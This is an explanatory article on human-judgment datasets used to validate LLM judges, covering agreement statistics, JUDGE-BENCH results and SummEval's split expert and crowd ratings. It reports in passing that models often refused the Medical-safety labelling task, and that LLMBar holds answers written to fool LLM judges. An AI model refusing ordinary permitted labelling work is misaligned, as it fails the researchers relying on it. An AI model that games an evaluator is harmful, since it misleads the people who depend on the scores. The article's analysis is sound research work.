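# Human-annotated datasets for judging the quality of language-model outputs: what they cover and how they were collected

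## What a human-judgment dataset contains and how an evaluator is checked against it

A human-judgment dataset is a published collection of texts together with people's judgments of how good those texts are. Most of the texts are machine-generated, such as summaries of news articles, translations and chatbot replies. Researchers use these datasets to test whether automatic evaluators, which are programs that score or compare generated texts, follow human judgments. Developers can rely on an evaluator's scores only if they do. Some evaluators are formulas that count shared words, and others are LLM judges, which are language models prompted or trained to grade text.

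Automatic evaluators exist because human judgment is expensive and slow. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost about 8 cents and a label from GPT-5.2 about a tenth of a cent. In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues complained in *BLEU* that human evaluation of a translation system could take months, while developers wanted to know the effect of changes they made every day. Their substitute, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with translations by people. To justify it, they still needed human judges. Ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese rated five English translations of each of 50 Chinese sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Three of the translations came from machine systems and two from human translators. BLEU ranked the three systems and two translators in the same order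 as the judges did.

Papineni and colleagues also complained that the labour of human evaluation can't be reused. A published dataset makes it reusable, at least for testing evaluators, because people judge the texts once and researchers can test every later evaluator against those judgments.

### One item from start to finish

In an invented example, summarization system A writes a three-sentence summary of a news article about a bridge closure. The article and its summary form one item, the unit that an annotator judges. Annotators answer the question "How well does the summary cover the main points, from 1 to 5?" This question and the form of answer it allows are the annotation scheme. Three annotators from an annotator pool, perhaps of crowdworkers or professional editors, answer 5, 5 and 4. The dataset's makers then merge these answers into one aggregate label, here the mean, 4.67. For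 a yes-or-no question, they would usually take the majority vote.

Suppose an evaluator takes the same article and summary and returns a score of 70 out of 100. A single item can't show how well that matches the human score of 4.67, because the two scores use different scales. With many items, researchers can check whether the evaluator's scores rise and fall with the human scores or, where both use the same categories, how often they match.

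A useful dataset keeps all of these parts. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) converted 20 datasets to a common format with fields for the text, the instructions, the aggregate judgment and, where available, the individual answers. Individual answers can't be reconstructed once they are discarded, and without them nobody can estimate the upper bound, which is the best match with the labels that an evaluator could reach given how much the annotators disagree.

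### Four ways of asking

Annotators may rate a text on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for fluency, or give it a right-or-wrong label. They choose the label from a few categories, usually two, such as "consistent" or "inconsistent" for a summary compared with its article.

In more detailed schemes, annotators highlight each error and rate its severity, and a formula turns these marks into a score. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) analyzes translation data in which each minor error lowers the score by one point and each major error by five. In less detailed schemes, annotators pick which of two texts written for the same request they prefer, sometimes with the option of a tie, and don't score either text.

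The annotation scheme largely determines which statistic makes sense. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists accuracy, correlation coefficients and Cohen's kappa as the usual measures for LLM judges. Bavaresco and colleagues use kappa for categorical labels and Spearman correlation for ratings.

### Agreement on labels

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two parties give the same label. Its weakness is luck. Two people who each say "yes" nine times out of ten, without reading anything, will agree on about 82% of items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

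$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the raw agreement, and $p_e$ for the share of items on which the two parties would match by luck alone, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa can also be negative.

The correction bites hardest when one label dominates. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, work through cases like these, in which two raters each sort 100 items into "yes" and "no":

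| Labels | Both yes | Only rater 1 yes | Only rater 2 yes | Both no | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Skewed | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |
| Very skewed | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the very skewed case, each rater says "yes" 95 times. The agreement expected by chance is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, slightly more than the raters reached. They also never agreed on a "no". If "no" means "this answer is unsafe", they did not agree on any unsafe answer, and the 90% agreement figure does not show this. An evaluator that always said "yes" would match either rater 95% of the time, with a kappa of exactly 0.

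Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 for one rating dimension, although 78.6% of the ratings matched exactly and the rest were one point apart. Nearly every item had received the same rating, so there was almost no variation for raters to agree on. It is therefore sensible to report both kappa and percent agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both because safety labels are often lopsided.

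Even then, raw agreement and kappa may not describe the same items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, and found that a raw agreement of 85% went with a kappa of about 0.48. The size of this gap is more likely to come from ties than from balanced labels, the explanation they give. Their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, and their kappa apparently includes them. They say balanced labels raise chance agreement, but the table shows that balanced labels lower it, and 85% agreement on two evenly used labels gives a kappa of 0.70.

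Kappa handles two sets of labels. Krippendorff's alpha also handles any number of annotators, missing answers and rating scales. It equals one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the answers were random. On a rating scale, a 1 against a 5 counts as a far larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives the customary cut-offs: 0.80 is satisfactory, and below 0.67 the data are too unreliable for firm conclusions. In human-judgment datasets, alpha mostly describes how far the annotators agree with one another, which is called inter-annotator agreement.

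### Agreement on order

Often an evaluator only has to put texts in the same order as people do, without reproducing their scores. Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank and measures how closely the two sets of ranks agree, from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed). Kendall's tau compares pairs of texts. It takes the number of pairs that the evaluator and the people order the same way, subtracts the number they order in opposite ways, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the evaluator orders the same way as people do. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 equals a pairwise accuracy of 75%.

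An evaluator's scores can correlate strongly with human scores without matching them. If an evaluator scores every text exactly one point higher than a human does, their Spearman correlation is 1, but they never give the same score. Of the 54 LLM judges in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also passed a test that compared their kappa with the kappa among the human annotators.

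Ties can also make tau misleading. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives a small example in which people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. Evaluator X returns 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, and evaluator Y returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Out of 15 pairs, X gets one wrong and Y gets six wrong, because Y gives different scores to four translations that people scored equally. The most common version of tau still gives them nearly the same score, 0.78 for X and 0.77 for Y. Three other versions, which the yearly WMT competition for translation metrics used at various times, give Y a perfect 1. Pairwise accuracy with credit for correct ties reflects the difference, giving X 0.93 and Y 0.60. Ties were common in the English–German data that the paper studied, where 53% of the pairs had tied human scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error.

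### Single texts and whole systems

Adding two more articles and a second system, B, to the bridge article example gives six summaries, each with three ratings and an evaluator's score.

| Article | System | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Human mean | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 | 70 |
| 1 | B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 | 55 |
| 2 | A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.33 | 50 |
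| 2 | B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.00 | 65 |
| 3 | A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.00 | 90 |
| 3 | B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 | 60 |

A system-level check averages each system's scores before comparing the systems. People give system A an average of 3.67 and system B an average of 3.00, while the evaluator's averages are 70 and 60. Both rank A above B, so the evaluator's pairwise accuracy is 100% on this single pair.

At item level, the same evaluator does worse than chance. Six summaries make 15 pairs, and it orders only five of them as people do, for a pairwise accuracy of 33% and a tau of −0.33. The Spearman correlation is −0.37. It gives its highest score to the summary that people liked least. Perhaps it simply scores longer summaries higher, and system A writes long ones even when it gets the story wrong. The evaluator would then pick the better system because of length rather than quality.

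(The annotators' own alpha on these ratings is 0.61, below the customary minimum, although no two of them ever put two summaries in opposite orders. Annotator 2 is generous and annotator 3 is strict, and alpha counts that as disagreement.)

Whether an evaluator should be checked on whole systems or on single items depends on its use. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) argue that people mostly use translation metrics to decide which of two systems is better, so they measured pairwise accuracy across 4,380 systems, using 2.3 million human judgments. Papineni and colleagues had also conceded in a footnote that BLEU needs to match human judgment only on average over a test corpus and will often miss on single sentences. But anyone who wants to filter out individual bad answers, or pick the best of several drafts, needs an evaluator that works on single items.

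Evaluators usually match human judgments better when ranking systems than when judging individual outputs, because scattered errors cancel in an average. The earlier studies reviewed in *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) found this pattern for automatic metrics. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges decide 4,000 comparisons between chatbot answers, each of which already had one user's vote. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed only weakly with the votes (kappa 0.27), but its ranking of the nine chatbots was close to the human ranking (tau 0.89), with two of the 36 pairs reversed. Some of the weak agreement must come from the votes themselves, since another user might have chosen differently.

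Averaging did not bring every judge's ranking close to the voters' ranking. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, with 15 of the 36 pairs of systems reversed. It favoured Anthropic's chatbots much more than the voters did, and averaging does not remove that kind of bias. Han and Kim caution, though, that with only nine systems, a rank correlation alone is not enough to distinguish bias from random error.

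The correlation also depends on which systems are compared. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper about search engines, points out that a high correlation is easier to get with many systems that range from poor to excellent. A developer more often has two or three good systems that differ slightly, and a high correlation across systems of widely varying quality is weak evidence that the evaluator can tell similar ones apart.

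Item-level correlations also depend on which texts are compared with each other. One method, which *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets out as a formula, computes a correlation among the outputs for each source text and then averages these correlations. In the example above, the evaluator is right about article 1 and wrong about articles 2 and 3, so the three correlations are 1, −1 and −1, with an average of −0.33. The other common method pools all the texts, which can raise an evaluator's correlation if it can tell which sources are hard. On English–German translations from 2024, DiIanni and Deutsch included an evaluator that saw only the source text. They used Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the scores come to a straight line. This evaluator's correlation with the human scores was zero when computed source by source, but 0.26 when pooled,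 compared with a pooled correlation of 0.15 for BLEU.

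## Twenty datasets tested with the same judges: JUDGE-BENCH

Scores from different studies are hard to compare because each study picks its own judges, prompts and statistics. Finding out which kinds of human judgment a language model can reproduce requires running the same judges on many datasets. Bavaresco and colleagues did this with JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets. They gave its roughly 71,500 items to 11 language models and compared the models' answers with the human labels. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2025, but the main runs on commercial models date from June 2024, so the results are about GPT-4o and other models from that time.

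(JudgeBench, without the hyphen, is an unrelated set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.)

### What the collection covers

| Material judged | Dataset | Items | Annotation scheme | Annotator pool | Annotators per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from linguistics publications | CoLA, CoLA-grammar | 1,043 each | Labels | Experts | – |
| Replies in human conversations | Switchboard, DailyDialog | 100 each | Ratings | Non-experts | 3–6 |
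| Users' messages to chatbots | ToxicChat | 5,654 | Labels | Experts | – |
| Safety of chatbot replies | DICES-990, DICES-350 | 1,340 together | Labels | Crowdworkers, some experts | About 70 or 120 |
| Medical questions and answers | Medical-safety | 3,701 | Labels | Experts | – |
| Translations, English–German and Chinese–English | WMT 2020 | 34,096 | Ratings | Professional translators | 3 |
| Translations, same language pairs | WMT 2023 | 19,833 | Ratings | Professionals and semi-professionals | – |
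| News summaries | SummEval | 1,600 | Ratings | Experts and crowdworkers | – |
| News summaries | NewsRoom | 420 | Ratings | Non-experts | 3 |
| Factual consistency of news summaries | QAGS | 953 | Labels | Non-experts | 3 |
| Dialogue replies | Topical-Chat, Persona-Chat | 60 each | Ratings and labels | Experts | 3 |
| Recipes | Recipe-generation | 52 | Ratings | – | – |
| Reasoning written by GPT-3 | ROSCOE | 756 | Ratings and labels | Experts | – |
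| Solutions to logic problems | Inferential strategies | 300 | Labels | Experts | – |
| Pairs of answers to an instruction | LLMBar | 419 | Choice between two | Experts | – |

A dash means that the paper's overview gives no value, usually because the collection has only one answer or one average per item. JUDGE-BENCH lists no individual ratings for SummEval, and therefore no upper bound, but such ratings exist. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used a release with three expert ratings and five crowdworker ratings for every summary.

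Three quarters of the items are translations, but they don't dominate the averages because Bavaresco and colleagues average over datasets rather than items. The 52 recipes therefore count as much as the 19,974 Chinese–English translations from 2020. The researchers also split some datasets, so ROSCOE enters the average for labels four times, once for each source of its questions, and DICES enters it three times.

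### Five datasets of human writing

Five of the 20 datasets don't test the judging of model outputs at all, because people wrote the texts.

CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, contains 10,657 example sentences from 23 linguistics publications, each marked by its author as acceptable English or not. JUDGE-BENCH uses 1,043 of them. CoLA-grammar records which of 63 grammatical constructions each of the same 1,043 sentences contains, so it tests knowledge of grammar more than judgment of quality.

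Switchboard and DailyDialog are also called acceptability datasets, but their annotators rated how plausible a reply is in its conversation. The Switchboard conversations are telephone calls, and the DailyDialog ones are written dialogues that imitate everyday talk. Annotators agreed more on these two (alpha 0.57 and 0.59) than on any other rated dataset in the collection for which the paper reports alpha. ToxicChat has labels for whether a user's message is toxic and whether it is a jailbreak, an attempt to trick a model into producing unsafe content. A judge that does well on ToxicChat may be good at screening incoming messages, which is a different task from grading answers.

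Leaving these five datasets out lowers GPT-4o's average kappa from 0.28 to 0.25 and its average Spearman correlation from 0.50 to 0.48. The remaining datasets still include some human writing, because Topical-Chat, Persona-Chat and Medical-safety mix human and machine replies.

### Prompts, scores and missing answers

Bavaresco and colleagues had the annotators' instructions for ten of the datasets and used them as prompts. For the other ten, they wrote prompts from the task descriptions and definitions in the original papers, so the judges and the annotators may have answered slightly different questions on those datasets. Every prompt ended by telling the judge to choose one of the permitted answers and not to explain its choice.

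Some replies contained no permitted answer, and the researchers replaced each of these with a random one. This keeps the number of items equal across models, but it means a low score can reflect either bad judgment or a failure to answer in the required form. A model that judged perfectly but answered only half of the items would get a kappa of about 0.5. Commercial models could produce only five tokens (words or pieces of words), which probably made the problem worse, since a reply that opened with an explanation was cut off before it reached a label.

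The main results cover the six models that gave valid replies at least 98% of the time overall. The rate was sometimes much lower on individual datasets, and not only on the safety sets. GPT-4o gave valid ratings for 87% of the SummEval items and scored 0.35, while Mixtral-8x22B, an open model, gave valid ratings for all of them and scored 0.54. At least a little of that gap must come from GPT-4o's random ratings.

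Changing the prompts did not consistently improve the results. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its kappa on LLMBar's adversarial pairs rose from 0.58 to 0.67, but its correlation on recipes fell from 0.78 to 0.67. Adding four worked examples helped the smallest of three models on the WMT 2023 translations, where its English–German correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.19, but hardly helped the other two.

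### Scores from 0.84 down to −0.24

GPT-4o's averages, a kappa of 0.28 on labels and a Spearman correlation of 0.50 on ratings, describe almost none of the datasets well:

| Dataset | Statistic | GPT-4o | Range over six models | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural pairs | Kappa | 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.84 | – |
| QAGS | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.13 to 0.72 | 0.74 |
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | Kappa | 0.58 | 0.06 to 0.58 | – |
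| Medical-safety | Kappa | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.01 | – |
| DICES-990 | Kappa | −0.24 | −0.24 to −0.09 | 0.27 |
| ROSCOE, school mathematics | Spearman | 0.82 | 0.68 to 0.83 | – |
| Recipe-generation | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.32 to 0.78 | 0.65 |
| WMT 2020, English–German | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.20 to 0.63 | 0.81 |
| NewsRoom | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.36 to 0.59 | 0.62 |
| SummEval | Spearman | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.54 | – |
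| Topical-Chat | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.28 | 0.56 |
| WMT 2023, English–German | Spearman | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.23 | – |

The upper bounds are estimated from how closely individual annotators matched the aggregate label, and a model can exceed them, as GPT-4o did on recipes.

Each pair in LLMBar has one answer that follows the instruction and one that doesn't. If the better answer comes first half of the time, GPT-4o's kappa of 0.84 on the natural pairs means that it picked the better answer in about 92% of them. In the adversarial pairs, the worse answer was written to fool an LLM judge, and GPT-4o's rate drops to about 79%. Mixtral-8x7B's kappa fell from 0.54 to 0.06, which is barely better than chance. The task is the same in both sets, so validating on natural pairs alone would have missed this weakness.

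The two sets of English–German translations differ just as sharply. GPT-4o scored 0.63 on the 2020 set but 0.22 on the 2023 set, where all six models scored between 0.14 and 0.23. Since strong and weak judges scored so similarly, the low scores are more likely due to the data than to the judges. The 2020 labels combine three ratings by professional translators on a scale from 0 to 6. For 2023, the collection has only one score per translation, on a slider from 0 to 100. If that score comes from one person, it is noisier than an average of three. The translation systems may also have become harder to tell apart, but this can't be checked with JUDGE-BENCH.

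Some of the scores rest on very few items. With 60 dialogue replies, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to differ significantly from zero. GPT-4o's average of 0.26 on Topical-Chat is barely above that threshold, and only two of the four rated qualities exceeded it. The difference between GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B on this dataset (0.26 against 0.28) is too small to be meaningful.

No model was best at everything. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B tied on average kappa, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on acceptability and verbosity, and the two Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency. All of the models did poorly at predicting how engaging people would find a dialogue reply. Bavaresco and colleagues conclude that anyone using an LLM judge should first validate it on human labels for the task at hand, and the variation in the table supports this.

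### Safety scores that are partly artefacts

The scores are lowest on Medical-safety and DICES, but they reflect more than how well the models judge safety.

Medical-safety pairs questions from a medical-advice forum on Reddit with answers. Experts labelled how serious each question was and how risky each answer was. GPT-4o gave a valid reply only 35% of the time, averaged over the two labels. Models often refused, copied parts of the prompt or started to help with the medical problem. With random labels in place of the other 65%, a judge whose valid replies were all correct would have scored only about 0.35.

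This can't be the whole explanation, however. Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Gemini 1.5 gave valid replies to 96% or 97% of the items, so random replacement had little effect on their scores, but their kappas were −0.03, −0.02 and −0.03. Either the models could not reproduce the experts' categories from the prompt they got, or something else is wrong with the task.

Nearly all the models' replies on DICES were valid. Annotators had labelled chatbot replies as safe, unsafe or unsure, and Bavaresco and colleagues report that the models tended to choose "Unsure" or "Unsafe" rather than "Safe". This tendency lowers agreement but does not by itself produce a negative kappa, because a model that avoided "Safe" regardless of the conversation would score about 0. GPT-4o's kappa of −0.24 means that its labels matched the human ones less often than expected by chance.

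The stronger models also scored further below zero. On DICES-990, Command R+ scored −0.09, while OLMo-7B, the weakest model overall, scored 0.00. When the researchers tried a prompt for DICES-350 that explained safety more fully, Llama-3.1-70B's score against the expert labels fell from −0.13 to −0.36. It is odd that a clearer question made a capable model worse. My guess is that the meaning of a label or question was reversed when the data was converted, but a real difference between the models' and annotators' ideas of safety would have the same effect. The annotators agreed only weakly with each other (alpha 0.14 on DICES-990), so even a good judge would not have scored high.

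These four rows pull the average down a lot. Without Medical-safety and the three DICES rows, GPT-4o's average kappa is 0.42 instead of 0.28.

### Comparisons that run across different tasks

Bavaresco and colleagues report that on datasets with ratings, every model's ratings correlated better with those of non-experts than with those of experts. They speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features, which models also pick up.

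Another explanation is that the experts and non-experts mostly judged different things. Non-experts rated the plausibility of conversational replies and the quality of NewsRoom summaries, while experts rated translations, dialogue replies and reasoning. Even among the expert-rated sets, GPT-4o's correlations range from 0.17 on Chinese–English translations to 0.82 on mathematical reasoning. Because the tasks differ so much, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of expertise.

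A fair comparison needs both groups to judge the same items, as they did in SummEval. Narayanan found the opposite result there. A Qwen2.5 judge with 32 billion parameters correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts, depending on the quality rated, and at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The experts had also seen one another's ratings before a second round, so expertise was not the only difference between the groups, but SummEval is still better evidence on this question than a dozen datasets without shared items.

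The same problem affects the other headline comparison, that models match people better on human-written text than on machine output, because the machine-written group includes the troubled safety sets. For GPT-4o, the average kappa is 0.43 on the three labelled sets of human writing and 0.25 on the rest. Leaving out Medical-safety and DICES raises the second figure to 0.42, which nearly closes the gap. For Llama-3.1-70B, it reverses the gap slightly (0.38 against 0.41), while Mixtral-8x22B and Gemini 1.5 keep a gap of about 0.1. Bavaresco and colleagues connect the pattern to earlier findings that language models favour their own writing, but it may reflect only the difference between judging grammar or toxicity and judging reasoning or dialogue.

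Among the datasets with ratings, only Switchboard and DailyDialog contain human-written text, and together they have 200 items. GPT-4o averaged 0.68 on these two and 0.48 on the other rated datasets. Annotators also agreed most on these two, which makes it easier for any judge to score high.

### Newer judges on parts of the collection

No published study appears to have run newer judges on all 20 datasets. Several studies have used one or two of them, most often SummEval, and their results suggest that the 2024 scores understate what LLM judges can do, only partly because models have improved.

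*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares GPT-4o with newer models on SummEval. Averaged over the four qualities, GPT-4o's Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.56, compared with 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.58 for the larger of two Qwen3 models and 0.51 for Llama 4 Maverick. The only clear gain over GPT-4o was on consistency, where Gemini scored 0.75 and GPT-4o 0.61. GPT-4o's average correlation was 0.21 higher than in JUDGE-BENCH. The set-ups differed, and Pearson correlations differ somewhat from the Spearman correlations used in JUDGE-BENCH, but the choice of study evidently mattered more here than the choice between GPT-4o and a newer model.

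Studies even differ in how they compute the human label from the same ratings. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) takes the median of SummEval's three expert ratings as the correct answer, while Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, take the mean.

Han and Kim's judges are much more recent: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The average of their five scores had a Kendall's tau of about 0.5 with the SummEval experts' scores. Tau is usually lower than Spearman correlation on the same data, so this agreement is probably well above GPT-4o's in JUDGE-BENCH, where its Spearman correlation was 0.35.

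On Topical-Chat, the five judges together reached a Spearman correlation of about 0.74, against GPT-4o's 0.26. Averaging five judges helps, and the models have improved, but the data also differ. Han and Kim count 360 replies to 60 conversations in this dataset, while JUDGE-BENCH lists only 60 items. JUDGE-BENCH also reports an alpha of 0.08 among the annotators, which is close to no agreement. GPT-4o's low score is therefore probably due as much to JUDGE-BENCH's version of Topical-Chat as to GPT-4o itself.

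Rewording the instructions did not reliably help in 2024, and it did not help Han and Kim either. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the parts of the scoring instructions on which the judges disagreed most. On SummEval, the judges then agreed more with one another (alpha rose by 0.07) but no more with the experts.

How much newer judges improve on GPT-4o seems to depend on the kind of label. Norman and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, on three datasets outside JUDGE-BENCH. On MT-Bench, whose labels record people's preferences, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.45 and the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 0.51. On the unrelated JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, GPT-4o had 0.31 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.88. If the same holds for JUDGE-BENCH, rerunning it with newer judges would show the largest gains on the logic problems and LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where a careful reader can work out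 the right answer.

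## Ratings of summaries by experts and crowdworkers

Nobody can work out the correct score for a summary in this way, so its label depends on who rates it and what instructions they follow. Many tests of LLM judges on summaries use the SummEval dataset. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) calls it a key reference for validating such judges, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* used it in October 2026 to test 17 open-weight models. SummEval has one set of ratings from experts and another from crowdworkers, and the two are almost unrelated.

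### How SummEval's ratings came about

For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) picked 100 articles at random from the test portion of CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news stories with bullet-point highlights that serve as reference summaries. The developers of 16 neural systems published between 2017 and 2019 supplied a summary of each article, for a total of 1,600.

Annotators rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Coherence applies to the summary as a whole, whose sentences should build on one another rather than just list related facts. Consistency means that the article supports every statement in the summary. Fluency applies to individual sentences, which should have no grammatical, capitalization or formatting errors. Relevance means that the summary includes the important content and leaves out repetition and excess detail.

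The annotators saw each article with five summaries at a time, one of which was always the reference, as a common point of comparison. Five crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each summary. They had to live in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia and have at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate. They earned about $12 an hour. Three experts rated the same summaries under the same instructions. Two had written conference papers on summarization, and the third had written about it in a senior thesis.

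After one round, the experts agreed with one another slightly less than the crowdworkers did (alpha 0.41 against 0.49). In a second round, the experts could see each other's scores. An expert whose score was more than two points from a colleague's had to recheck it if the other two experts' scores were within a point of each other. If scores were that far apart with no clear outlier, all three experts rechecked their scores. Alpha rose to 0.71. Some of this rise probably comes from corrected mistakes, but some may be conformity, because experts with outlying scores rechecked them while seeing the majority's. Fabbri and colleagues recognized this risk and encouraged the experts to remain critical.

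They then averaged each pool's scores for every summary and found a correlation close to zero between the pools. Three summaries of a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace illustrate the difference. The experts gave a clean, accurate summary 5.0 on everything, while the crowdworkers gave it between 3.4 and 3.8. Another summary says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover", and the experts gave it 2.0 for consistency, while the crowdworkers gave it 3.4. The third is accurate but garbled, with the word "camera" three times in a row. The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. The crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2, and seem to have lowered both scores because of the garbled wording.

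The expert ratings also barely distinguish most systems on consistency. Of 17 systems, including a baseline that copies the article's first three sentences, 12 average above 4.8. An evaluator's system-level result for consistency therefore depends largely on whether it identifies the two or three bad systems. Average coherence scores vary more, from 2.28 to 4.18. The experts rated the copied sentences at 4.16 for coherence and the human-written references at only 3.26, because many references are bullet points strung together, sometimes with advertisements for other stories.

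### One judge against two panels

Because of this split, an LLM judge can look usable when checked against the experts and useless when checked against the crowdworkers. Averaged over the four qualities, Narayanan's Qwen2.5 judge had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers.

Across six sizes of the judge model, the average correlation with the experts' ratings rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowd's ratings never got above about 0.05. A weak judge therefore can't explain the low correlation with the crowd. The experts' average ratings predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't guessing.

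To find out what each panel was responding to, Narayanan used eta-squared, the share of the variance in ratings that a grouping accounts for:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{x}_g - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the rating of one summary, $\bar{x}$ is the mean of all ratings, and $\bar{x}_g$ is the mean rating of the $n_g$ summaries in group $g$. Eta-squared by system would be 1 if every system always got its own fixed score, and 0 if all systems had the same average. In the invented example with the bridge article, eta-squared for the human means is 0.12 by system and 0.75 by article, because people disliked both summaries of article 3 and the systems differed less.

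Even random ratings give a value above zero, because group averages differ by luck. For 1,600 summaries the expected value is 15/1,599, or about 0.01, with 16 systems, and 99/1,599, or about 0.06, with 100 articles. SummEval's two panels look like this in comparison:

| Quality | Judge–expert correlation | Judge–crowd correlation | Expert–crowd correlation | Eta-squared by system, experts | Eta-squared by system, crowd | Eta-squared by article, experts | Eta-squared by article, crowd |
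|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

In SummEval, the system that wrote a summary accounts for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but for no more of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings than would be expected by chance. The crowdworkers' ratings therefore can't be used to compare systems, which is SummEval's main purpose. Even an evaluator that ranked the 16 systems perfectly would look useless if it were judged against those ratings.

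The article explains only 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd's ratings, and chance alone would give 6%, although Narayanan describes the ratings as varying mainly by article. According to the paper's reliability estimates, about 83% of the variance in the crowd's averages is reproducible, so roughly two thirds of the variance comes from reproducible differences between individual summaries. Five people agreed that some summaries were better than others, but this agreement was unrelated to the system, the experts' opinion or the summary's length (no correlation with length exceeded 0.09).

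It is hard to think of a quality like that. A clerical error that attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summary of the right article could produce the same pattern. Each summary's five ratings would have moved together, so the crowdworkers would still agree with one another. Differences between articles would remain, but differences between systems would disappear. The small correlations between the panels also fit this explanation. They are largest for relevance, where the experts' ratings depend most on the article, and almost zero for consistency, where those ratings don't depend on it. This is speculation, and the garbled Buckingham Palace summary counts against it, because the crowd did give that summary the lowest fluency score of the three. Narayanan confirmed that the data reproduce the published alphas, but alpha within a panel would not reveal such an error.

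Crowdworkers distinguished the four qualities modestly less than experts did, with an average correlation between qualities of 0.54 in the crowd's ratings and 0.44 in the experts'. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* describes the crowd as rating the qualities almost interchangeably. The split between the two groups can't be accounted for by the more familiar explanation that crowdworkers formed one overall impression and gave it four times, because the groups' overall scores correlated at only 0.07.

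Both panels are reliable by the usual standards, but a check of reliability alone would not have shown that either was right, or even that they disagreed. Because the panels differed in procedure as well as in members, Narayanan warns against treating the result as evidence that crowdworkers do poor work. The warning is fair, but the crowdworkers' ratings are still the wrong ones for validating an evaluator that ranks systems. The study also tested only one family of judges, with one prompt per quality.

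### Why fluency scores can look worse than random

Even with the expert ratings, an evaluator's result depends on which statistic is used. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, agreed with the experts. The models' alphas were between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance, but on fluency they were −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. The crowdworkers' alpha with the experts on fluency was also negative, at −0.39.

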